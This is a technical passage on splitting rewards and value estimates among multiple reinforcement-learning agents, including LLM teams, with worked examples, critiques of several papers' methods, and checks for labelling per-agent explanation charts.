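| DE-MADDPG | −6.27 | −0.30 |
| DE-MADDPG with two added training techniques | −4.87 | −0.41 |

The paper reports a 55% improvement in team reward for the last version. About half of this comes from splitting the rewards, and the rest from general techniques that curb overestimated values and replay informative experience more often. The split has a more striking effect on individual rewards, as agents with mixed rewards were bad at keeping a set distance from someone, even though this is easy to learn. It also saves computation, since 25 agents need about as many critic parameters as 10 agents do under MADDPG.

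A chart for one bodyguard would have two bars, protection and distance. The method removes the explicit weight between the rewards, but adding the two adjustments gives each a weight of one, so the designer still sets the balance through the size of the rewards. The protection value depends on the joint action, while the distance value is local and averages over the other bodyguards' actions.

More recent systems use separate critic outputs for each agent or team. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a central critic has an output for each agent, trained on that agent's own return. If a designer moves some reward from one agent to another, both agents' training signals change even though the team total doesn't. In *HARL-A* (2025), a test framework for opposing teams, each team needs its own critic. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a single critic trained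 on their total drifts towards zero whichever team is winning. Neither system splits an agent's return into components such as delivery and energy, but both could by adding outputs.

### Individual rewards that harm the team

Two rewards can still conflict when each has its own critic. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a set of small tasks in which individual rewards range from useful to harmful.

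In one useful example, five slow predators chase two faster prey. Each predator earns individual rewards for getting close to a prey and touching it, but the team earns its reward only when at least two predators touch the same prey. Agents that learned from the team reward alone hardly improved because they rarely earned it, while those that learned from individual rewards alone did fairly well.

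In another task, four agents look for two landmarks, and at least two agents have to reach a landmark together to discover it. Each agent receives a penalty for its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. When the agents discover one landmark, the penalty jumps because the other is far away, so agents learned to stay where they were. None of the existing methods in the comparison found more than one landmark.

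In the last of these tasks, the rewards conflict directly. Three agents must attack a landmark together and avoid hitting one another, but the landmark is a fifth of the size of an agent, so they can't all reach it without colliding. Wang and colleagues included in their tests a method that adds the signals from two critics, much as DE-MADDPG does. It did well early on, when getting close to the landmark served both rewards, and then got worse as the conflict grew.

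IRAT gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the individual reward and acts in the simulator to gather experience. The team policy learns from the same experience to maximise the team reward, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions. Early in training, a penalty for disagreement pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so it picks up basic skills quickly. This penalty gradually weakens while a second one, which pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, grows stronger, so the individual policy starts to explore where the team reward is high. After training, only the team policy controls the agent.

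IRAT did best in all three tasks and in a simulated football match. In the match, the team reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered position, shooting, passing and possession. IRAT averaged six goals a game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players that learned only from individual rewards scored well at first, but after about 15 million steps they scored fewer goals, apparently because they had found better ways to earn individual reward. Players that learned only from goals eventually caught up with IRAT, so the individual rewards saved a lot of training time but did not raise the final level of play.

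This makes an IRAT agent easy to explain incorrectly. The values for passing and possession come from training the individual policy, but the finished agent follows the team policy. A chart that combined these values with the team values would mix predictions about two different policies. To make the chart usable, an engineer would have to hold the team policy fixed and relearn every component value under it.

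Researchers still study conflicts of this kind. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), an agent must find and hold a key to earn its individual reward, but avoid the key to help earn the collective reward. A chart with a separate bar for each reward would at least make this reversal visible.

### Teams of language models

Researchers now train teams of language models with similar mixtures of rewards. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, treats role-specific rewards as a separate category. Zhao and colleagues, who cite the bodyguard work as an inspiration, give agent $i$ the reward $\alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}$, with $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments. One of their teams has a coder, which writes a program, and a tester, which writes tests for it. Their main rewards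 are as follows.

| Who receives it | Component | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Share of reference tests that the program passes | 1.0 |
| Coder | Program compiles | 0.1 |
| Coder | Program runs on a sample of tests without crashing | 0.1 |
| Coder | Share of reference tests that the program passes | 0.8 |
| Tester | Tests run properly | 0.2 |
| Tester | A known correct program passes the tests | 0.8 |

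Each role has its own list of reward components, but the coder receives reward twice for the same pass rate, once as a team reward and once as its own. A chart with bars for "team success" and "own success" would show the same measurement twice.

Training then adds the rewards together and uses no critic. It samples four candidate replies at each turn, compares each reply's total reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by a measure of the group's spread. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes such replies more or less likely. Zhao and colleagues' method therefore has named rewards but no learned component values. The advantage could still be split exactly by component, because a reply's difference from the average total is the sum of its differences from each component's average. If a reply scores 0.6 above average, 0.5 of that might come from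 passing tests and 0.1 from compiling. This split would explain why training favoured the reply, but it would not predict later rewards.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) argues that a shared average fits specialised agents badly and can make training unstable, so its method subtracts each agent's own average from the reward and divides by that agent's own spread. This helps training, but one unit of advantage for the coder no longer equals one unit for the tester. Anyone who wants to add or compare bars across agents should use the original rewards.

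Individual rewards don't reliably fix poor teamwork either. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies "lazy" agents, which return nothing or copy their partner. It reports that training collapsed after 30 steps when a separate model's score was added for every turn.

Some strong recent systems drop individual rewards. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) gives every role the same reward for the final outcome. *s³* (2026) rewards a team if at least one member reaches the right answer, minus a penalty for the text it used. According to that paper, rewarding agents with their average score would encourage each of them to solve the problem separately and then argue towards agreement. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents on a single collective advantage, without estimating what each agent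 contributed. An organisation with eight hired specialists scored 39.0% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone, although organisations did not help with coding. A team can evidently learn to divide its work without individual rewards. However, an engineer who wanted to know why a specialist acted as it did would have no reward components to examine.

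### Three agents on a mobile network

Iturria-Rivera and colleagues learned component values for several agents at once. Their three agents adjust users' data rates every half second in a network simulator. The rates range from 0.5 to 10 megabits per second for augmented reality and from 10 to 30 for virtual reality and cloud gaming. The agents share rewards for delay, packet delivery and data rate, each based on the worst-off user. The rewards also include a bonus for improvements too small to change a score.

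Iturria-Rivera and colleagues adapt three existing value factorisation methods, which build a team value from per-agent values. VDN adds the agents' values. QMIX feeds them into a mixing network whose output never falls when an agent's value rises. QTRAN also learns a joint value directly and corrects for the difference between it and the sum of the agents' values. The study gives each method a separate set of networks for every component. It supports this with a theorem that the joint value splits by agent and component under strict conditions.

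During training, each agent picks the data rate with the highest sum of its three component values. The targets for all three components use the resulting joint action. With $C$ components, the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\Big(r_c + \gamma\, Q^{c}_{\text{team}}(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q^{c}_{\text{team}}(s,\mathbf{a})\Big)^2$$

Because $\mathbf{a}'$ is the same in every term, the training avoids the 20-versus-12 error.

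A version that needs less computation replaces the separate networks with shared layers and three heads. An adaptive version also adjusts how strongly each component affects the shared layers. When the component weights depended only on average reward, packet delivery always received the largest weight and training became unstable. The researchers then gave extra weight to components whose rewards varied a lot, which increased the influence of the other two.

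The study compares all nine combinations with Adjust Packet Size, a rule that changes data rates when measurements cross set thresholds. The figures are average percentage improvements over that rule.

| Method | Quality index | Jitter | Delay | Packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTRAN, separate networks | 7.0 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 60.1 |
| QTRAN, shared layers | 7.0 | 25.8 | 18.0 | 62.6 |
| QTRAN, adaptive | 8.8 | 33.6 | 26.3 | 63.1 |
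| QMIX, separate networks | 7.5 | 29.8 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| QMIX, shared layers | 8.6 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 67.6 |
| QMIX, adaptive | 10.7 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 67.9 |
| VDN, separate networks | 6.5 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 45.6 |
| VDN, shared layers | 7.1 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 69.2 |
| VDN, adaptive | 8.4 | 32.9 | 27.0 | 69.1 |

Adaptive QMIX did best on every measure except packet loss, where VDN with shared layers was slightly ahead. Sharing layers greatly reduced VDN's packet loss but lost part of its gains in delay and jitter. The table shows that the trained agents beat a fixed rule, but it leaves out ordinary VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which learn from one combined reward, so we can't tell from it whether splitting the reward helped or hurt.

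The researchers then examined the component values with users 200, 300 and 400 metres from the base station. Across three agents, three methods and three distances, packet delivery had the highest average value in 26 of 27 cases. The exception was the augmented-reality agent under QMIX at 300 metres, where delay was slightly higher. Data rate had the lowest values, some of them negative. The researchers conclude that packet delivery matters most, but a high average value is weak evidence for that, because only differences in value between actions affect which action an agent chooses.

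The study also compares actions, but in an unusual way. Comparing the chosen data rate with every alternative would take many charts, so Iturria-Rivera and colleagues define a reward difference fluctuation explanation, or RDFX. For each component, RDFX takes the highest value at any data rate and subtracts the average value at all higher rates, or at all lower ones. An invented example shows the problem with this measure.

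| Data rate | Packet delivery value | Data rate value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mbps | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 Mbps | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 Mbps | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The agent picks 6 Mbps. Compared with 8 Mbps, an ordinary RDX gives +4 for packet delivery and −2 for data rate, which is a real trade-off. The RDFX for higher rates takes packet delivery's best value, 9, and subtracts the average of its values at the higher rates, 8 and 4, which gives +3. The data rate component is best at 8 Mbps, and no higher rate exists, so the formula subtracts 5 from itself and gives 0, which hides the disadvantage of 6 Mbps. The explanation again maximizes each component separately. The two maxima, 9 and 5, add up to 14, but no data rate has a total value above 11.

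The negative half of the MSX was always empty because the formula subtracts an average from the maximum of the same values, which can never give a negative result. This would happen whatever the agents had learned, so it isn't evidence that they valued their choices above any higher or lower rate, as the study concluded. The lack of disadvantages also weakens the finding that, at some distances, the positive half contained only packet delivery, since packet delivery had nothing to outweigh. The most informative result may be that delay mattered more in comparisons with higher data rates, and data rate more in comparisons with lower ones, as an engineer would expect.

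The shared rewards also limit what we can conclude from the results. Because every agent learns from the lowest score, the height of the augmented-reality agent's packet-delivery bar may reflect another user's connection. The exception at 300 metres may likewise have little to do with the augmented-reality user's own delay.

If each agent had its own score, the program would record nine rewards at each step instead of three and learn a value for each, with the joint action as input. The augmented-reality agent's packet bar would then show the value for the augmented-reality user's packets. But if the agents still maximised the lowest score, the nine values would not add up to the team's value. For example, if two users take turns scoring 1 and 0.5, each averages 0.75, but the lowest score is 0.5 at every step. A chart of their own scores would therefore make the team look better off than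 it is.

Assigning the team's shortfall to the user with the lowest score would make the penalties add up correctly. At each step, that user would receive a penalty equal to the gap between its score and 1, and the others would receive none. Users tied for the lowest score would split the penalty equally. The two alternating users would then have average penalties of 0.25 each, which add up to the team's average shortfall of 0.5. Apart from the improvement bonus, the nine penalty values would account for the whole team reward and show which user's connection was lowering it. They would not show which agent's data rate was responsible, because one user's traffic can crowd out another's.

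## Checking what a per-agent value measures

A network output labelled "robot A, delivery" may not measure robot A's deliveries. One check is to add up the values for all agents and components and compare the total with the team's value. This catches mistakes that change the total, but passing the check is weak evidence that each value belongs to the agent in its label.

### When the values must add up

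Suppose the team reward is the sum of every agent's reward components. If each value takes the full state and joint action as input, and all the values refer to the same policies, then

$$Q_{\text{team}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \sum_{c \in C_i} Q_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

This follows from linearity of expectation, as it does for a single agent, and it holds however strongly the agents affect one another.

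The per-agent values add up to the team value however badly a designer divides the reward. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021) points out that the designer could, for example, credit the first agent with the whole team reward and the others with nothing.

Local values, which use only one agent's own state and action, are much easier to learn. Fifty robots with 100 possible states each have $100^{50}$ joint states, but a program that treats them separately needs 5,000 entries. The ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft estimate the value of a whole fleet by adding up the drivers' local values.

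A local value averages over whatever the agent can't see. Suppose robot B yields to robot A in 80% of their meetings at the corridor, and doesn't yield in the other 20%, when it has an urgent job that A can't see. Going is worth 8 delivery points to A if B yields and 3 if it doesn't, while waiting is always worth 6. A's local value for going is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 3 = 7$, so a chart of local values always shows going as 1 point better than waiting, even when B has an urgent job and going is 3 points worse.

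### When local values are exact

Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out when local values add up exactly. They assume fixed policies and rewards that depend only on each agent's own state and action. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities for moving from each joint state and action to the next. Two agents are separable if

$$P = \sum_{j} x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

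Each $P_A^{(j)}$ is a transition matrix for A alone, and $\otimes$ combines it with one for B as if the two moved independently. A separable system is therefore a weighted sum of independent systems, though some weights may be negative. If no such sum exists, the agents are entangled. Chen and Peng took the term from quantum physics, which uses a similar formula for particles but doesn't allow negative weights.

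The algebra in their proof implies a simpler test. Two agents are separable exactly when the probabilities for each agent's next state and action depend only on that agent's current state and action. The two agents' next states and actions may still be correlated.

Chen and Peng illustrate this with two drivers. A dispatcher flips a coin for every order, sends one driver and leaves the other idle. The drivers' actions are tightly coupled, since one works exactly when the other doesn't. But the next coin flip ignores where both drivers are, so A's prospects depend only on A's own position and current job. With 1 for working and 0 for idling, the transition matrix is

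$$P = \tfrac12\, P_A^{0} \otimes P_B^{1} + \tfrac12\, P_A^{1} \otimes P_B^{0}$$

and the drivers are separable. If the dispatcher sent the nearest driver instead, A's chance of getting the next order would depend on B's position, and they would generally be entangled. The corridor robots are entangled too, because A's choice affects where B can be a moment later.

To prove that separable agents have exact local values, we follow A's reward over future time steps. Let $r_A$ list A's reward for each of its own states and actions, and let $e$ be a column of ones. Then $r_A \otimes e$ lists A's reward for every joint state and action, and this reward doesn't depend on B's state or action.

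1. A's expected reward one step ahead is $P(r_A \otimes e) = \sum_j x_j\, (P_A^{(j)} r_A) \otimes (P_B^{(j)} e)$.
2. Each row of a transition matrix adds up to 1, so $P_B^{(j)} e = e$. B drops out, leaving $(\bar P_A r_A) \otimes e$, where $\bar P_A = \sum_j x_j P_A^{(j)}$.
3. The result again depends only on A's state and action, so the same step works repeatedly. A's expected reward $t$ steps ahead is $\bar P_A^{\,t}\, r_A$.
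4. Discounting and adding these rewards gives A's local value, $Q_A = \sum_t \gamma^t \bar P_A^{\,t}\, r_A$.

The same argument gives $Q_B$, and the two add up to the team value. The matrix $\bar P_A$ also matches the average transitions in A's own records, so A can learn the right value without observing B.

The fourth step guarantees that the total is correct and that A's local value is correctly labeled, because that value equals A's own return calculated with full knowledge of B. The proof doesn't depend on $r_A$ being A's whole reward, so it also applies to A's delivery component.

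### What entangled agents can still add up to

Chen and Peng also prove a converse. If local values add up exactly for every choice of the two agents' rewards, the agents must be separable. In an entangled system, the sum can still be exact for particular rewards, such as when all rewards are zero. So if the local values of entangled robots add up exactly, changing a reward may make the sum inexact.

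The proof is by contradiction. In an entangled system, there is some reward $v$ for B whose future amount depends on A's situation in a way that B's local value can't represent. If B has this reward and A has none, A's local value must equal the missing part. Changing B's reward to $-v$ reverses the sign of that part, so A's local value must change too. But A's own reward is zero in both cases, so a value based only on that reward can't change.

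If A's value may also use B's reward, an entangled system can sometimes have an exact sum. Chen and Peng give an abstract example, which two robots can make concrete. At every step, robot A appears at the left or right dock at random. Robot B always moves next to the dock where A is now. B earns 1 point for each step it spends at the left dock, and A never earns anything. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the team value is

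$$1\,[\text{B is left}] + 0.9\,[\text{A is left}] + 4.05$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The 4.05 comes from later steps, when B has an even chance of being at the left dock. Here are three ways to divide the value between the robots when both are on the left.

| Values | Robot A | Robot B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own returns, using the full state | 0 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
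| Own returns, using each robot's own data | 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Local values fitted to the team value | 0.90 | 5.05 | 5.95 |

The values in the last row use only local information and give the correct total, but the 0.90 listed for A is B's reward. The middle row assigns each reward to the correct agent, but its total is wrong. Only the full-state values have both the correct total and the correct assignment, so a designer who needs local values has to choose which error to accept.

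### How large the error can be

For entangled agents, Chen and Peng measure how far the system is from the nearest separable one. In the strictest version, this distance $E$ is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event at the next step. If each agent learns from its own data, the error in the team value is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A^{\max} + r_B^{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

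where $r_A^{\max}$ and $r_B^{\max}$ are the largest sizes of the agents' rewards at one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $E = 0.01$ and both limits equal to 1, the bound is $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 2 / 0.01 = 7.2$. The team value itself is at most 20. A one-point gap in probabilities sounds negligible, but the guarantee allows an error of more than a third of the highest possible value.

In the corridor example, the two joint actions had team values of 12 and 8. Local values are guaranteed to rank them correctly only if each error stays below 2, which requires $E$ to be less than about 0.0028 under these reward limits. A longer horizon makes the guarantee useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $E = 0.01$, the bound is 792, although the team value can't exceed 200.

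A label needs a bound for one agent, and the proof also gives one. The error in A's own local value is at most $4\gamma E_A r_A^{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $E_A$ measures only how far A is from being independent. Half of this bound covers the difference between the real system and the nearest one in which A is independent, and the other half covers the difference between that system and the one A learns from its own records. The bound also works for a single component. If $\gamma = 0.9$, A's battery reward is at most 0.1 in size and $E_A$ is 0.01, the battery value can be wrong by at most 0.36.

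These bounds are worst cases, and the actual error can be far smaller. In the dock example, $E_A$ is 0 and $E_B$ is 0.5, which gives a bound of 180, but the actual error is 0.45. A very small $E$ is therefore good evidence that local values are safe, while a large $E$ is only weak evidence that they are unsafe.

### Estimating entanglement from a simulation

A large system has too many joint states to check them all and find the strict $E$. Chen and Peng also prove that the same formula bounds the average error, with $E$ averaged over joint states and actions according to how often they occur. An engineer can estimate an upper limit on this average, $E_A$, as follows.

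1. Run the policies in a simulator and record the joint states and actions.
2. For each record, calculate the probabilities of A's next state and action using all the available information.
3. For each of A's own states and actions, find the one set of probabilities that comes closest to these on average.
4. Average the remaining absolute differences and halve the result.

The search in the third step is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. If every agent moves by its own rules and only the choice of actions is coupled, the engineer can compare the probabilities of A's actions without considering the movements.

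Suppose a central controller sends robot A through the corridor on 80% of A's visits and holds it back on the other 20%, depending on B. The best guess from A's own state is that A always goes, which gives an average gap of 0.2 at the corridor. If A spends 5% of its time there and its other actions don't depend on B, the estimated $E_A$ is $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. But people are most likely to ask for explanations at the corridor, where the dependence is twenty times the average. A bound based on the average is therefore of little use there, and of even less use after a rare accident.

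Large teams can be less entangled than small ones. Chen and Peng study restless bandits, in which a controller activates a fixed number of its $N$ identical agents at each step. For example, a health service may be able to contact only some of its patients each day. An index policy gives every state a priority and activates the agents whose states have the highest priorities. Under such a policy, and subject to two technical conditions that rule out chaotic behaviour, each agent's average entanglement is at most $C/\sqrt{N}$ for some constant $C$. When there are many agents, the share in each state hardly varies, so an agent's chance of being active depends almost entirely on its own state.

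The agents' errors add up to a team error that grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. If the team value grows in proportion to $N$, a team four times as large has at most twice the error and four times the value, so the limit on its relative error halves. Chen and Peng simulated teams of up to 1,800 agents with four states each, and the error never exceeded 3% of the team value. This result is useful to an operator with thousands of identical robots. The theorem doesn't cover a parcel carrier and a stock scanner, which do different jobs and have no large group to average over.

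Adding shared information to local values may also help. Chen and Peng extend their results to agents that all observe an outside signal, such as the current order. Each local value can then include the order as an input, and only the remaining dependence between agents counts as entanglement.

### A theorem with two definitions

In their mobile-network study, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also argue that the team value is a sum of local values, one for each agent and component. The proof of their theorem assumes that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are sums over agents:

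$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i r_i(s_i,a_i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i F_i(s' \mid s_i,a_i)$$

The theorem's assumption about transitions is so strict that it excludes even two robots that don't affect each other, which is the easiest case for local values. Suppose each robot independently chooses left or right and ends up where it chose. The probability that both end up on the left is 1 if both choose left and 0 for the other three combinations. In any sum $F_1 + F_2$, the values for "both left" and "both right" must together equal the values for the two mixed choices. Here the first pair totals 1 and the second totals 0, so the probability can't be written as such a sum.

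The proof also uses two definitions of an agent's value. It first defines

$$Q_i = r_i(s_i,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} F_i(s' \mid s_i,a_i)\, V_{\text{team}}(s')$$

where $V_{\text{team}}(s')$ is the team's expected return from the next state. This adds agent $i$'s immediate reward to a share of everybody's future rewards. Later, the proof defines $Q_i$ as agent $i$'s expected discounted reward alone, splits that into components, and substitutes the result for the original $Q_i$.

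The two definitions disagree even in a simple case. Suppose agent 1 earns 0 and agent 2 earns 1 at every step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the two $F_i$ are equal. The original definition gives values of 4.5 and 5.5, while the later one gives 0 and 10. Both pairs add up to 10, so checking the total wouldn't reveal that one definition had been substituted for the other.

The dock example shows that the theorem can fail. The example meets both assumptions because the next joint state depends only on robot A's current position, but local values based on each robot's own reward add up to 5.50 instead of 5.95. Values under the original definition do add up to 5.95, but they can be 4.95 for robot A, which never earns a reward, and 1.00 for robot B.

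The split into components still holds by linearity of expectation, but the split between agents doesn't. The theorem wouldn't cover the study's own experiment anyway, because the team reward there depends on the worst-off user and isn't a sum of individual rewards.

### When only the team reward is recorded

VDN, one of the methods in that study, adds up per-agent values and adjusts them until the total predicts the team's return. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VDN, states that these values needn't correspond to any specific reward. If one agent's values all rise by 50 and another's all fall by 50, the total, the training error and both agents' choices stay the same, though a chart of the values would look very different.

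Adding a constant doesn't affect a reward difference explanation, which compares two actions of the same agent. But the comparison can also be ambiguous if the training data contain few joint actions. Suppose the data for one state at the corridor include only two cases. Either A waits and B enters, for a team value of 12, or A goes and B yields, for a team value of 8. Both rows below fit these data exactly.

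| Fit | A waits | A goes | B enters | B yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

According to the first row, A gains 3 points by going, but according to the second, it gains 4 by waiting. Trying other combinations, such as both robots entering, would narrow down the possibilities. Even then, the difference would measure how A's action affects the team's reward. In the dock example, every exact fit gives A 0.9 more on the left than on the right, and all of that 0.9 comes from B's reward.

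The values can still match the agents' contributions in practice. In one of the games that Sunehag and colleagues tested, two players pick up objects and carry them to a drop point. The team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off, and the program gets no information about who scored. In a plot of one play-through, each player's value generally rose just before that player scored. The players saw only their immediate surroundings, so each player's own observations best predicted its next score. They also shared one set of network weights, which makes it harder for training to raise one player's values and lower the other's. This doesn't guarantee the same result in a warehouse.

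QMIX constrains per-agent values even less, because it only requires that the team value never falls when an agent's value rises. If A's network doubles all its values and the mixing network halves them again, the team value stays the same even though A's values have doubled. A's values can therefore be used to rank its actions, but not to measure how much better one action is than another.

If QMIX is split by component and each component has its own mixing network, an agent's delivery and delay values needn't be in the same units. Suppose action X has a delivery value of 10 and a delay value of 0, while action Y has 0 and 6. An agent that adds the two values picks X. But if the delivery network halves its input and the delay network leaves its input unchanged, X contributes 5 to the team and Y contributes 6. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues use separate networks for each component, so their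 version of QMIX may make this error.

### Trying to recover individual rewards

Other methods aim to give each agent its own reward. LOMAQ, developed by Zohar and colleagues, works best with recorded individual rewards but can also estimate them from the team's reward. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward that the team receives only at the end of an episode. *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents CAST, which allows individual rewards to combine in more complicated ways than a sum.

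| Method | Recorded reward | Main assumption | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMAQ, individual rewards | One per agent | Agents' best outcomes are compatible | Each agent's own return |
| LOMAQ, team reward | Team's, at each step | Team reward is roughly a sum of local rewards | One split that fits the total |
| TAR² | Team's, at the end | Every agent gets a positive share | One split that fits the total |
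| CAST | Team's, at the end | Individual rewards combine in a reversible way | Individual rewards on an unknown scale |

In LOMAQ, a network gives each agent a local score for every action, and the agent uses these scores to choose what to do. Another network combines the agents' scores to predict one agent's own return, or the total return for a group. A chart that explains returns should show this prediction rather than the local scores, which don't measure return.

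Separate predictions work only if the highest team value equals the sum of the highest values each agent could get. At the corridor, A's return is at most 7 and B's is at most 8, for a total of 15, but the best joint action gives only 12. The condition fails because the robots' interests conflict, which is when people most need separate explanations. Treating A and B as one group satisfies the condition but leaves a single value for both.

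Another difficulty is that estimated individual rewards can depend on a training setting as well as on what the agents did. Zohar and colleagues show this with two agents and one landmark. The team earns 1 point if either agent reaches the landmark, and still only 1 if both do. A model that summed individual rewards learned to predict 2 points when both agents were there. The researchers then added a joint reward that could depend on both agents. This corrected the total, but the individual rewards fell to zero and the joint reward accounted for all of it. Adding a small penalty on the joint reward made the individual rewards informative again.

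In tests with 15 agents, LOMAQ with estimated rewards eventually performed as well as it did with recorded ones. The estimates are therefore useful for training, but this doesn't show that they credit the right agents. Chen and Peng also fit local rewards to a team reward, and they bound the extra error in the total by the average misfit divided by $1-\gamma$. A misfit of 0.1 per step can therefore add up to 1 point of error at $\gamma = 0.9$. This bound covers only the total, so it doesn't show whether each agent gets the right share either.

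TAR² multiplies the final team reward by two weights, one for the time step and one for the agent:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R_{\text{team}}$$

TAR² divides the team's reward using positive weights, with the agent weights adding up to 1 at each step and the time weights adding up to 1 over the episode. The model bases the agents' shares on approximate Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over the orders in which the team could form. Training fits only the total, so if the team earned 10, shares of 9 and 1 fit as well as 5 and 5. If agent A actually earned 12 and agent B lost 2, TAR² can't assign B a negative reward, because every share of a positive total is positive. Kapoor and colleagues give theoretical guarantees that the best policies and the direction of the learning updates stay the same, but these don't imply that the shares equal the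 agents' true rewards.

CAST assumes that nobody records the individual rewards and that some reversible function turns them into numbers that add up to the team reward. Zhang and colleagues state that the method can identify which features of the state affect each agent's reward. That would help an engineer check a label, for example by showing that the reward labelled "robot A, delivery" depends on A's parcels. The method also recovers each individual reward, but only up to an unknown transformation that preserves or reverses the order. A reward of 3 might appear as $\log 3$ or as −3, so a chart can't add the recovered values or compare them between agents.

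Zhang and colleagues argue that learning from the transformed rewards leads to the same policy as long as the transformation preserves their order. This isn't generally true when rewards add up over time. Without discounting, an agent would prefer two rewards of 3 to a reward of 0 followed by one of 5, because the totals are 6 and 5. Squaring preserves the order of nonnegative rewards but changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the agent would switch to the second plan.

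### Checks before labelling a bar

Before putting an agent's name on a bar, an engineer should hold all the policies fixed and run the following checks.

1. **Find the training target.** It should contain a separately recorded reward for the agent and component in the label. If the log contains only a team reward, the bar can't be a direct measurement of one agent's reward.
2. **Replay the situation.** Start a simulator from the same state and joint action, add up the named agent's discounted component, and average over many runs. If the totals have a standard deviation of 4, then 400 runs give a standard error of 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, stopping after 44 steps leaves out about 1% of the largest possible value. Repeat this for the alternative action, because an error in either value can change the comparison.
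3. **Move the other agents.** For a local value, keep A's state and action the same and start B in different states, including rare ones such as having an urgent job. If A's measured return changes enough to reverse the comparison, replace the local value with one that takes the full state and joint action as input.
4. **Switch off the other agents' rewards.** Relearn the values without changing anybody's behaviour. A's bars should stay where they are. In the dock example, A's fitted value would drop from 0.90 to 0, which exposes it as B's reward.
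5. **Train the values again from different random weights.** If the team total stays the same but A's bars move, the split is arbitrary. Stable bars can still have the wrong label, so this check can't replace the others.

If a VDN value fails the check on the other agents' rewards but gives stable and accurate comparisons for the team, the engineer can still use it. An accurate label would be "effect of A's action on the team's deliveries" instead of "A's deliveries". A QMIX value needs a weaker label because it can rank A's actions but can't measure the difference in deliveries between them.

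## Explaining why one agent chose its action

Once the component values have passed these checks, an engineer can use them to answer questions such as "Why did robot A wait?" Every such question implicitly compares the action with an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a car that took road A. Asking why it did so means asking why it didn't take another route, and the answer, that road A saved time, comes from working out how long the other route would have taken. With two robots, "Why did A wait rather than go?" is still incomplete, because the result of going depends on what robot B does. The engineer also has to decide whose rewards count as A's reasons.

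### When the reasons belong to another agent

Suppose robot A maximises the team return and waits at the corridor while robot B enters. The reward difference explanation (RDX) of waiting over going has four bars: −2 for A's delivery, −1 for A's battery, +6 for B's scanning and +1 for B's delay. They add up to 4 points, the margin by which waiting beats going.

Both of A's own bars are negative, so a chart limited to A's components would show that waiting was worse for A in every respect. An engineer might then look for a fault that doesn't exist.

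The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) works the same way across agents as within one. The disadvantages add up to $d = 2 + 1 = 3$. B's scanning advantage of 6 outweighs them on its own, so MSX⁺ contains only that. The just-insufficient advantage is $v = 6 - 6 = 0$. Either disadvantage exceeds it, and the rule selects the larger, so MSX⁻ contains A's delivery. The explanation is that A waited so that B could scan, even though waiting was worse for A's own deliveries. Whenever one advantage is sufficient, $v$ is 0 and MSX⁻ contains only the largest disadvantage.

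An agent's own rewards can explain even less than this. In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) trained 30 agents in pairs and rewarded each agent for how much closer its partner got to a goal. An agent's movements had no effect on its own reward, so a chart of its own components would be blank. Agents that maximised their own rewards made no significant progress. In another task, agents earned points for reaching either of two goal regions, but an agent that entered the other team's region penalised every member of that team. The other team's region was the nearer one about half the time. An agent that passes it to reach its own team's region gives up some of its own reward, and only the penalties it spares the other team can explain why.

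Now suppose A maximises its own return. It goes, and the RDX of going over waiting is +2 for delivery and +1 for battery. B's losses of 6 and 1 are consequences of the decision, so they belong in a separate chart. A's choice has no disadvantages to outweigh, so both halves of the MSX are empty. Delivery still matters twice as much as battery here, so an empty MSX⁺ is not a sign that all components are equally important, although Iturria-Rivera and colleagues interpret it that way in their network study. A programmer also has to treat this case separately, because the formula alone would return the largest advantage as the smallest set that exceeds 0.

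### What the other robot is assumed to do

The chart for waiting compares two joint actions that differ in both A's action and B's. B enters if A waits and yields if A goes. If B instead entered in both cases, the robots would meet in the corridor when A goes and have to back out, which gives the values in the last column.

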